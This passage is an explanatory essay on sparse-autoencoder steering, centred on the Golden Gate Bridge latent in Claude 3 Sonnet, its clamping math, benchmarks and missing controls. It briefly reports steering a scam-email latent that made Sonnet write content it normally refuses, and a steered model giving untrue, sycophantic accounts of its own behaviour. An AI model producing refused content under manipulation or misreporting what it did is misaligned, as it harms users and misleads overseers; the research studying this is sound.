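There may be no right dictionary size if the bridge latent would split in a larger dictionary and merge with others in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues argued this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents decompose into more general ones. For example, a latent for Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. The bridge latent could plausibly decompose into San Francisco, bridges and landmarks, which would fit the mix of topics among its nearest latents.

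Even then, the latent could be useful and the concept real, just as "water" is a good name for something made of hydrogen and oxygen. The important question is whether Sonnet treats the combination as one thing, and decomposing the decoder direction can't answer it.

A more radical possibility is that directions are the wrong kind of unit for describing concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values form a continuous shape, or manifold, in a model's activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the days of the week form a loop and colors form a curved surface. These shapes affect what the model writes. When the researchers moved the model's activity gradually from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday", its predictions also changed gradually.

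An autoencoder can capture such a shape with a small group of latents that are all active at every point on it and whose relative strengths give the position. It can also tile the shape, with each latent active in only one region. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to produce a messy mixture of the two, with many redundant latents. They think this could explain why dictionaries trained on the same model differ, since a continuous shape can be divided in many equally good ways.

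A landmark's location is a point on a continuous scale, and the bridge latent's nearer neighbors roughly follow the map, from San Francisco itself out to Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. Templeton and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that language models represent latitude and longitude. The bridge latent might therefore partly represent one region in a map of places, and its weak responses to other San Francisco landmarks would come from overlap between neighboring regions. Geography can't be the whole explanation, however, because the neighbors also include Skye, which is much farther from the bridge than many ordinary American towns that few people visit.

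Cosine similarity can't reliably distinguish a tile from a member of a group. Bhalla and colleagues found that similar directions are not always enough to identify the latents that cover one shape, and instead used statistics on which latents are active together. Members of a group tend to be active together, while tiles for different regions tend not to be. For the bridge, this would mean comparing how often the Alcatraz latent is active when the bridge latent is with how often it is active in general. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), examines how such shapes affect dictionaries as they grow. The worry is that a larger dictionary could use its extra latents to divide one shape into ever smaller pieces, without finding anything new.

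Instead of using a single dictionary of directions, Shafran and colleagues divide a model's activity into regions, each with a center and ten directions along which activity varies. Concepts often spread over several regions. A larger area for emotions, for example, includes one region for happiness and another for surprise. Of 670 regions they checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, but only 20% shared a theme with all three. That supports looking for a concept in a neighborhood, but it also shows that neighbors often differ in meaning. The results don't show whether a model really uses regions or directions, because each method finds the kind of structure it is built to find, as *Projecting Assumptions* would predict.

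Researchers could instead group latents by how they affect the model's output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. They used three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and focused on latents involved in identifying which country a city is in. Removing a latent consistently pushed the scores in a single direction for only 5 of 7,715 latents in one dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third. Between 14% and 36% of the latents had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Most of the rest had no clear pattern.

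A latent always contributes the same decoder direction, so the variety in its effects must come from how later layers use it. Two latents with similar decoder directions could therefore have different effects, and the Alcatraz latent's closeness to the bridge latent doesn't guarantee that Sonnet uses them in the same way. If Sonnet uses the bridge latent to represent the bridge, its effects should vary with the question. Removing it should make "San Francisco" less likely after a question about location and "orange" less likely after a question about color. A direction that always promoted the same few words would seem to reflect a tendency to mention the bridge more than knowledge of it.

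## Steering: clamping the latent and the model that called itself the bridge

Distances between decoder directions show which latents lie near the bridge latent, but not how its direction affects Sonnet. Steering tests this by adding the direction to Sonnet's activity and looking at what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping the latent, holding it at a fixed value whatever the input.

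### How clamping works

At each token position, clamping takes four steps:

1. The autoencoder encodes the residual-stream vector x and rebuilds it as x̂. The difference, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.
2. The researchers replace the bridge latent's activation with the value they have chosen, and leave every other latent alone.
3. The decoder computes a new reconstruction, x̂′, from the edited activations.
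4. The researchers add the old error back. The result, x′ = x̂′ + e, takes the place of x, and Sonnet's later layers run on it as usual.

The researchers clamp the latent at every token position in both the user's question and Sonnet's answer. The model's weights stay the same.

Keeping the error matters because the dictionary leaves up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activity unexplained. If the researchers had passed on only the reconstruction, the later layers would have lost that information, and any odd behavior might have come from the loss rather than the latent.

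Keeping the error also makes the edit much simpler than the four steps suggest. Call the latent's current activation f, the chosen value c and the decoder vector d. The reconstruction is a sum in which only one term changes, so:

x̂′ = x̂ + (c − f) d

Adding the error, x − x̂, cancels the reconstruction:

x′ = x̂ + (c − f) d + (x − x̂) = x + (c − f) d

In the units that Templeton and colleagues report, let a = f‖d‖ be the current activation, t = c‖d‖ the target, and u = d/‖d‖ the decoder direction scaled to length 1. Then:

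x′ = x + (t − a) u

Clamping therefore adds the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, scaled by the target activation minus the current one. The contributions of the other latents cancel.

Suppose the latent's highest observed activation is m and it is clamped to 10m. On a token unrelated to the bridge, where the latent's activation is zero, clamping raises it by 10m. On the token that activates the latent most strongly, clamping raises it by 9m. The increase is nearly the same on every token, and afterwards the latent has the same value on "bridge" as on "pretzel". If the later layers still distinguish words about the bridge from other words, they must be using other parts of the model's activity.

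### Why ten times the maximum

Templeton and colleagues express the target as a multiple of the latent's highest activation in the dictionary's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and the multiple they needed varied a good deal from latent to latent:

| Latent | Multiple of its maximum | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
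| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Functions that add numbers | 5 | Treated code that multiplies as code that adds |
| Code errors | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Internal conflicts | 2 | Admitted that it could not forget a word on request |
| AI assistants | −2 | Called itself a person |

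All the positive values are above the range the latents reach on ordinary text, perhaps because steering one latent alone has to make up for the related latents that would normally be active with it. Shrinkage probably also contributes, since it lowers the observed maximum and so makes the multiples look larger.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" doesn't report what happens when the bridge latent is clamped to one, two or five times its maximum. We therefore don't know at what strength Sonnet starts to mention the bridge, or whether it first starts talking about San Francisco in general.

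Steering at around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, typically makes the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever. A plausible reason is that language models usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. If a push of ten times the maximum is half as long as the original vector and at a right angle to it, rescaling leaves the original content at 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 89%, of its usual size. A push of 100 times the maximum would be five times as long as the original vector and would leave the original content at about 20%. The vectors at different positions would then be much alike, which could easily make the model get stuck on one token.

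### What Sonnet said about its physical form

The best-known result is an exchange that Anthropic quoted when it announced the research. When asked "what is your physical form?", Sonnet normally answered that it had none because it was an AI model. When the bridge latent was clamped to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and added that its physical form was the bridge itself.

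The steered answer is false, but it is grammatical and on topic, since Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by naming a physical object. The question also favored this effect, because Sonnet's normal answer names no physical object that the bridge would have to replace. Templeton and colleagues don't say how many questions they tried or how often Sonnet identified itself as the bridge.

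Clamping the transit infrastructure latent to five times its maximum had a milder effect, making Sonnet bring up a bridge but not claim to be one. The two latents come from different dictionaries, and each multiple is relative to the latent's own maximum, so we can't tell which clamp was stronger. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the bridge latent has a special influence on how Sonnet describes itself. Clamping the latent for AI assistants to minus two times its maximum also changed Sonnet's description of itself. When asked "Who are you?", Sonnet said that it was a person who was there to help.

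### Golden Gate Claude

Later in the week of the paper's release, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Sonnet, called Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours. Anthropic stressed that it had changed the model's internal activity, rather than telling it to play a part or finetuning it on new examples. The announcement gives no figure for the strength of the steering, which may have differed from the paper's setting of ten times the latent's maximum activation.

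According to Anthropic, the model would suggest spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. A request for a love story produced one about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Users got similar results. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it would suit the bird's orange color and "beautiful suspension cables". The recipe he requested for chocolate-covered pretzels called for a gallon of seawater and a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks, and it included a step for wiping away any fog before pouring on the chocolate.

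These answers keep the form the user asked for. The recipe has numbered steps and a list of ingredients that includes flour, sugar and chocolate. But the content suffers. One user, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), complained that the steering made the model misread questions, and wished for a slider to turn it down.

UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes a more playful test. A lab member selected some of the steered model's answers, presented them as an interview with a dementia patient, and asked Claude 3 Opus for a diagnosis. Opus's response noted that the patient kept returning to the bridge and made things up, but had intact grammar and fluency. This is one model's assessment of hand-picked examples, but it fits the other published transcripts. Later attempts at this kind of steering had trouble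 preserving fluency.

### Whether the model noticed

A user's transcript from 24 May 2024, *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), shows the steered model discussing its own behavior. The model began by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked who it was, though, it said that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, that it had no physical form, and that it was particularly fascinated by the bridge.

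So the steered model did not always say that it was the bridge. This is consistent with how clamping works. The edit adds one direction to the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, so whatever Sonnet uses to represent its identity as Claude was still there. Both could influence the answer, and which had more effect might depend on the wording of the question, the strength of the steering or chance.

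The model's accounts of its own behavior were unreliable. When the user asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, it denied any obsession. When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it said that it hadn't mentioned it in its first message, which was untrue. The user then proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. It agreed, but soon promised to describe itself "without mentioning the massive bridge this time". Later it declined to give its location because that would mean discussing the iconic bridge. After losing several times, it said that it clearly could not resist.

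The model evidently kept track of the rule while breaking it. Its admissions are weaker evidence that it noticed anything unusual about itself, because each one came after the user pointed out a violation, and the model was generally quick to agree with the user. Even one of its denials began with "You're absolutely right".

Another latent produced something closer to spontaneous self-correction. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic's researchers amplified a latent for slurs, the model alternated between using slurs and saying how terrible it was to do so. Newer Claude models can sometimes go further, detecting and naming a concept injected into their activity, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. In the experiments it describes, Anthropic injected a concept, such as betrayal, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

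### Trying the same thing with the Eiffel Tower

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the steering on Sonnet, but there is an openly documented attempt at something similar with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model. A publicly available set of autoencoders had one clear Eiffel Tower latent, number 21576, in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers. Its highest observed activation was 4.77.

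A good steering strength was hard to find because it depended on the prompt. When the experimenter asked "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model present itself as a large metal structure, but 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the experimenter asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

The experimenter then tested a range of steering strengths on 50 prompts and had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. Weak steering changed almost nothing. Over a narrow range of higher strengths, mentions of the tower increased while the other two scores fell. Beyond that range, all three scores collapsed, and the model wrote strings like "E E E E". The best strength was about twice the latent's maximum activation, or about half the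 typical length of the vectors at that layer.

At that strength, over a larger set of 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. To combine the three scores for an answer, the experimenter took their harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. The steered model averaged 0.44, while an unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer averaged 1.67.

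The experimenter applied the formula to each answer and then averaged the results, which is why the 0.44 is lower than the roughly 1.0 that comes from putting the three averages into the formula. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers got a zero on one or more of the three measures. The steering failed outright on many prompts and did reasonably well on others.

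The figures above come from adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction. Clamping the activation instead made the model mention the tower more, without lowering its other scores. Sampling less randomly while penalizing repeated tokens improved fluency.

Steering several Eiffel Tower latents at once barely raised the overall score. The experimenter tried two latents from different layers, and then eight from four layers, using an automated search to set their strengths. Fluency and instruction following improved somewhat, but the model mentioned the tower slightly less often.

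This result is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic needed such high values because it moved only one latent, but it isn't a very direct test. The score was noisy, so the search may have missed better settings. More importantly, the experimenter excluded latents for Paris, towers and landmarks in general, which are the counterparts of the latents that are active alongside the bridge latent on the word "Bridge". Eight latents for the same tower may have been redundant.

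### AxBench and the case against steering with latents

The scoring method came from *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) that had raised doubts about whether steering with SAE latents works well. They tested steering on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions, using half to choose the best steering strength and the other half to score the method.

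Averaged over the four layers, the methods scored as follows, again out of 2:

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of finetuning | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |

By the same reasoning, a score of 0.165 means that at least five in six answers steered with a latent failed completely on at least one of the three criteria.

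Difference in means is a simple method. It takes the model's average activity on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and steers with the result. Templeton and colleagues had tried nearly the same method on Sonnet for seven concepts, not including the bridge. The method matched the latents for two concepts and failed for the other five. But they used only one or two examples of each concept, while Wu and colleagues used 144 examples, half of them with the concept. The two results are therefore compatible, because latents have an advantage when examples are scarce but lose it when someone can generate many.

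Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the latent that had the right label with whichever latent best detected the concept in their training examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering got slightly worse, going from 0.165 to 0.157. For these models, then, how well a latent's encoder direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well its decoder direction will make the model write about it.

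Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the latents' labels, which were written by language models and often described particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They filtered out rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to steer well, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They then clamped these latents as Anthropic had, keeping the reconstruction error, and chose a separate strength for each latent.

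Latents selected this way came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and scored several times higher than the latents Wu and colleagues tested. Dropping the filter for steering ability made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement apparently came from choosing latents that closely matched a topic. Some of it came from easier topics, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. Prompting still scored higher overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

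### Why it seemed to work so much better on Claude

Golden Gate Claude is surprising compared with these results. It talked about the bridge in answer to almost anything and mostly stayed fluent, even though the latent may have been clamped at ten times its maximum activation, whereas the limit in Llama was about twice the maximum.

Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring steering strength in multiples of the latent's maximum. In Llama, twice the maximum was about half the length of a typical vector, so ten times the maximum would have been about two and a half times that length, and it is unsurprising that the model broke down well before that point. But if the bridge latent's maximum were only a twentieth of the length of a typical vector in Sonnet, ten times the maximum would again be half that length, the same relative strength that worked best in Llama. This could well be true,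 since shrinkage lowers the maximum and up to 300 latents combine to rebuild each vector. Checking it would require measurements that Anthropic has not published.

The choice of latent probably matters too. The bridge latent is among the clearest in a dictionary of millions, and Anthropic picked it by hand. Most of the AxBench latents had dubious labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results show how much that can hurt performance. A famous landmark is also easy to mention in almost any context. Yet the Eiffel Tower latent had these same advantages, and steering with it still worked poorly.

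Sonnet's size is another possible explanation, since a larger model might recover better from a disturbance. AxBench doesn't support this within the range of sizes it covers. Latents scored about 0.16 in the 2-billion-parameter model and about 0.17 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while prompting improved from about 0.71 to 1.07. Sonnet is presumably much larger than either, so its results could still differ.

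Clamping is less likely to explain the gap. Wu and colleagues added a fixed vector, x + tu, where Anthropic used x + (t − a)u. The two differ only by a, the latent's activation, which is zero when the latent is inactive. If the target t is ten times the latent's maximum activation, a is at most a tenth of t. If the target is twice the maximum, a can be as much as half of t. This might be why clamping helped with the Eiffel Tower, because adding a fixed vector would have pushed the model too far once it had started writing about the tower. But in tests on Gemma, clamping was less effective than adding a fixed vector, so its advantage doesn't seem to be general.

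Finally, the gap may be smaller than it looks, because nobody scored Golden Gate Claude in the same way. A judge would presumably give the pretzel recipe full marks for including the bridge, but perhaps only 1 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. An answer that ignored the question would score zero, however funny it was. People also shared the funniest answers, which may not have been typical. Among the reactions Mowshowitz collected, the researcher Stephen Casper criticized Anthropic for showing cherry-picked examples without comparing its method to simpler ones. Neel Nanda, who also works on interpretability, replied that the purpose was to understand autoencoders, not to beat other ways of steering. But Nanda thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen a steered model, and called the achievement "a difference in degree not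 kind".

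## What the steering result can and cannot establish

If the purpose of steering Claude was to understand autoencoders, as Nanda said, then the steering should be judged by how much it reveals about the latent, not how well it controls the model. Templeton and colleagues consider their steering results compelling evidence that their labels match how Sonnet uses the latents. The strongest form of their argument is that the label predicted the effect of steering. They chose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" by looking only at what activates the latent. When they then raised the latent on prompts where it is normally inactive, such as a question about Sonnet's physical form, Sonnet wrote about the bridge.

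The method did not guarantee the steering result. The autoencoder's training does not take into account what Sonnet writes, and Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond consistently to something and have no function. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because they also got effects that matched the latents' subjects when they steered with latents for code errors, scam emails and flattery. The result shows that the rest of the model can respond to the bridge latent's direction, and that the direction has something to do with the bridge. There are still at least three explanations of how the two are connected.

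### Three explanations of the same behavior

The most ambitious explanation is that the direction represents the bridge itself. Later layers would then process it as they do when the bridge is the topic, combining it with Sonnet's stored information about the bridge and with the user's question.

Alternatively, the direction might mainly promote words about the bridge. A language model gives every possible next token a score, which is roughly the dot product of the final residual-stream vector with a vector v for that token. Because each layer adds to the stream, anything the researchers add halfway up is still there at the top. Ignoring the rescaling before the last step, adding t units of the bridge direction u changes a token's score by about:

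t (v · u) + (whatever later layers contribute in response)

The first term doesn't depend on the later layers. If t = 200 and v · u = 0.02 for the token "Golden", its score rises by 4, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by e⁴, or about 55.

Promoting bridge words could be enough to produce the tolls, fog and suspension cables in Golden Gate Claude's answers. Sonnet's output depends on what it has already written, so once "Golden Gate" is in an answer, its ordinary knowledge of the bridge can supply these details without more help from the direction. A better test would use answers that contain no bridge words. For example, researchers could ask the steered model whether its body is made of (A) steel or (B) software and have it reply with one letter. Steering should favor A if the direction carries bridge content, but should make little difference if it only promotes bridge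 words.

The evidence that steering does more than promote certain words is stronger for some of Sonnet's other latents. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the addition latent and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. When they clamped the code-error latent to a large negative value and ended the prompt with the marker for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote a faulty function without its bug, although this depended on the details of the prompt. Favoring a fixed set of words would not easily produce either result. Templeton and colleagues report no comparable result for the bridge latent.

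Hoang and colleagues found that removing a latent in Gemma rarely shifts the scores in one consistent direction, which also suggests that pure word promotion is uncommon. However, they removed activations of ordinary size, and a push large enough to dominate the vector could well have a more uniform effect.

The third explanation is that such a large push also moves the vector along many related directions. Let m be the bridge latent's maximum activation, and suppose for illustration that later layers respond to any direction along which the vector moves by at least 0.5m. A push of 1m then affects only directions whose cosine similarity with the bridge direction is at least 0.5. A push of 10m affects every direction with a similarity of at least 0.05, including some that are similar only by chance. Sonnet might therefore be responding to a mixture of directions for San Francisco, landmarks,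 bridges and tourism, for which the Golden Gate Bridge is the best single answer.

This would explain how a large push on this latent can make up for the absence of related latents that are normally active alongside it. All three explanations could be partly true at once.

### Why "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is weak evidence of belief

When Sonnet was asked about its physical form and famously answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers were strengthening the bridge vector at every token, including "your" in the question and "I" in the reply. At those positions, the later layers received whatever Sonnet uses to represent itself together with a very strong bridge component. Saying that it is the bridge is one natural way to continue from that mixture, so the answer need not reflect a change of belief or identity, even though it sounds like one.

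Steering would have affected the word "Napoleon" just as strongly in a question about Napoleon. If the steered model also said that Napoleon's physical form was the bridge, its answer about itself would not be evidence of anything special about how it represents itself. Researchers could also steer only the question or only the answer. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model, acknowledges that steering the user's words may change how the model processes them, and suggests that steering only the response could give cleaner results.

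If the steered model believed it was the Golden Gate Bridge, that belief should also affect its other answers and persist when the question is reworded. But Golden Gate Claude told one user that it was Claude, though it may have been steered at a different strength from the model in the paper.

Another possible explanation is fiction, where objects often speak for themselves. Templeton and colleagues report that the latents related to Sonnet's representation of itself include one for normally inanimate objects that display desires, goals or sentience. They also warn against reading too much into such latents. For example, Sonnet might use latents for emotions to tell someone that it has none.

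### What models report about injected concepts

Experiments that ask a model about an injected concept test more directly whether it can detect that someone has changed its activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared trials with and without an injection. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept, such as "all caps", before it had written anything that would have let it infer the injection. Golden Gate Claude's admissions, by contrast, came only after the user had pointed out the problem. Even when Opus 4.1 correctly identified the concept, it may have made up the rest of its answer.

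*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar question and judges detection separately from identification. To count as identifying the concept, the model has to say that it noticed an injected thought about the right word or something closely related. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" would fail both tests, because it mentions the concept without reporting an injection. (Nobody had asked Sonnet about one.)

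A model's activity can also contain information that its statements omit. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but its residual stream contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits if the nine concepts were equally common.

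A steered model's description of itself can depend heavily on how the question is framed. Golden Gate Claude's denial that it was obsessed with the bridge is no better evidence than Sonnet's claim to be the bridge.

### The missing controls

Templeton and colleagues report none of the following controls for the bridge latent:

| Control | Result that would support bridge content | Result that would count against it |
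|---|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size | Sonnet behaves normally or produces unrelated errors | Sonnet claims some other physical form |
| The Alcatraz latent | Sonnet writes about Alcatraz | Sonnet writes about the bridge, or about San Francisco in general |
| A difference-of-means vector | It works, and points in nearly the same direction as the latent | It works equally well but points in a quite different direction |
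| Values within the normal range | Sonnet makes small, accurate changes that concern the bridge | Nothing changes, or Sonnet drifts toward San Francisco |

Steering Sonnet in a random direction would almost certainly not make it write about the bridge, but it would be a useful control. When Sonnet said it was the Golden Gate Bridge, it both claimed to have a physical form and chose the bridge as that form. If Sonnet claimed to be a lighthouse or a tree when steered by the same amount in a random direction, the size of the change would explain the claim to have a physical form, and the latent would explain only the choice of the bridge.

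Clamping the Alcatraz latent would test whether the effect depends on something specific to the bridge or something the two places share. If Sonnet then said "I am Alcatraz", that would be good evidence that each latent's direction is specific to its landmark. It would also further weaken the case that the bridge answer reveals anything about Sonnet's identity, because another landmark could take the bridge's place.

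The difference-of-means vector would depend heavily on the examples used to compute it. Subtracting Sonnet's average activity on sentences about cooking from its average on sentences about the bridge would leave San Francisco, bridges and travel in the vector. Subtracting its average on matched sentences about the Bay Bridge instead would remove most of what the two bridges have in common. If this second vector still made Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers could compare its direction with the latent's. If the two methods independently found the same direction, it would be more credible that this direction is Sonnet's own representation of the bridge. If many different directions made Sonnet write about the bridge, success with any one of them would be much weaker evidence.

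Setting the latent to values within its normal range would address the third explanation most directly, because this would shift related directions no more than the latent's usual activity does. But if the answer didn't change, the result would be ambiguous. The answer may also depend on related latents being active, and the rest of the prompt may outweigh a small change to one latent.

### The comparison with few-shot vectors

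Templeton and colleagues came closest to one of these controls when they compared difference-in-means vectors with some of Sonnet's other latents. The vectors matched two of the latents and failed to match five. The researchers built each vector from activity at the last token of a few examples, and adjusted its strength by hand until the output changed without becoming nonsense.

The two matches were for gender bias and agreement. The five failures were for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers also could not interpret any of the few-shot directions from the texts that most activated them.

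The choice of cases favored the latents, because steering with the latent had already succeeded for all seven concepts. The comparison therefore could not have found a case where the few-shot vector worked and the latent failed. The result shows that some successful latents have effects that a crude average from one or two examples does not, but it can't be used to estimate how often each method works.

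The bridge was not among the seven. It would have been easy to include, because the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" is enough to find the latent. It might also have been a fairly easy case for the few-shot method, because a named landmark is easier to isolate in a short example than sycophancy.

### Anthropic's follow-up on Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues noted that their method could mislead them if a latent's effects differed from what its activating examples suggest. They had seen no evidence of this in May 2024, but by October Anthropic had found some in the same model.

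The follow-up covered 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured Sonnet's accuracy on general knowledge questions and on biomedical research questions. For all 29, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The bridge latent was not among them, but if the same range applies to it, the published strength of 10 was twice the limit, and Sonnet was also less accurate on general knowledge when it called itself a bridge. Several of the other 2024 results, including those for addition and code errors, used strengths within the range.

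Within that range, the labels often predicted the main effect. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas a latent about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. A latent active on discussions of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The estimates are noisy because they are based on ten samples per question, but noise is unlikely to explain all of these differences.

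The equivalent result for the bridge would be its latent making Sonnet recommend Alcatraz more often than the Alcatraz latent did. Anthropic has reported no such measurements, and conversations with Golden Gate Claude would not have revealed the effect, because the bridge dominated its answers.

Steering a latent can have side effects even if its label is correct. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that written prompts about abortion and immigration had side effects comparable to those of steering. Sonnet may associate the two subjects, in which case even a perfect representation of one would affect answers about the other. But the side effects do show that a label based on activating examples doesn't fully predict what steering will do. The researchers concluded that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a latent to match its effect on the output.

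### Latents that detect and latents that steer

The encoder and decoder do different jobs, so some mismatch is to be expected. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input latents, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output latents, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They scored latents on both properties and found that latents rarely scored high on both. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded latents with low output scores.

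The bridge latent would presumably score high both on how clearly it responds to text and on how clearly steering it changes the output. A latent that responds clearly to text doesn't usually have a clear effect on the output, which makes Anthropic's successful prediction more impressive. But Anthropic chose this latent from a dictionary with about 12 million live ones, and some of those would have both properties even if the two were unrelated. Templeton and colleagues don't report how many latents they steered, so we can't tell how often their labels failed to predict the effect.

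Later tests disagree about how useful the output score is. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports that selecting latents by this score improved steering in three models, although selecting them by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token worked better. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using a language model to choose latents based on descriptions of both what activates them and how they affect the output. Over the full range of possible cutoffs, this method did 30.5% better than the output score. It also did 23.2% better than using every latent. If both percentages use the same measure, the output score did slightly worse than no selection. A latent's effects seem to contain information that its activating examples lack, but a single score may not capture it.

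### Steering grids

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined what a single steering demonstration can miss. They varied the steering strength and compared steering with one latent, several latents together, and random directions that disturb the residual stream by a similar amount. The bridge result covers only one of these combinations, one latent at one strength.

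In Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, they studied a latent whose strongest examples were disclaimers in which the model says that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or feelings. They asked the steered model eight questions about itself, 12 times each, at five strengths:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

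Raising the latent removed disclaimers, which would not be expected if it simply represented them. At +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. But most of these answers soon became repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 met the researchers' standard for intact text.

A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a cleaner result. When the researchers lowered it to −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share in which the model called itself "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. 88.9% of the answers remained intact. The label described what the latent responded to but did not predict the shift to "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents for other coherent changes of this kind and confirmed none, partly because Qwen's text broke down at the strengths they needed, so they do not estimate how common the problem is.

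A full sweep of steering strengths might show Sonnet recommending San Francisco sights at one strength, discussing the bridge at another and speaking as the bridge at a third. In that case, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would describe only part of what the direction does. The sweep should also include negative values. If the direction represents the bridge, negative steering should make Sonnet less likely to mention the bridge without much affecting other subjects.

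Pushing the model in random directions tests whether the size of a push alone explains its effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tire. They measured the variety of words in the answers as a fraction of the unsteered model's. Raising one latent reduced variety to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for pushes of the same size in random directions, and lowering it reduced variety to 0.27, compared with 0.90.

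Pushing along a latent's direction can do much more damage than pushing along an arbitrary one, even to unrelated tasks. This makes it less likely that a large enough push in any direction would have made Sonnet behave as strangely as it did. But we would also expect this result if pushing along a latent moves many other directions that the model uses. A large random push also did damage in Qwen, where it reduced word variety to 0.65 of normal, so a fair comparison has to consider the kind of damage as well as whether there is any.

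Their measurements also cast doubt on a common way of checking steered text. Tests for very short answers and repeated words or characters found no problems in some sets of answers whose word variety was only about a third of normal. Published bridge transcripts seem coherent, but they are a selection, and Anthropic has published no such measurements for a representative set.

### Predicting side effects before steering

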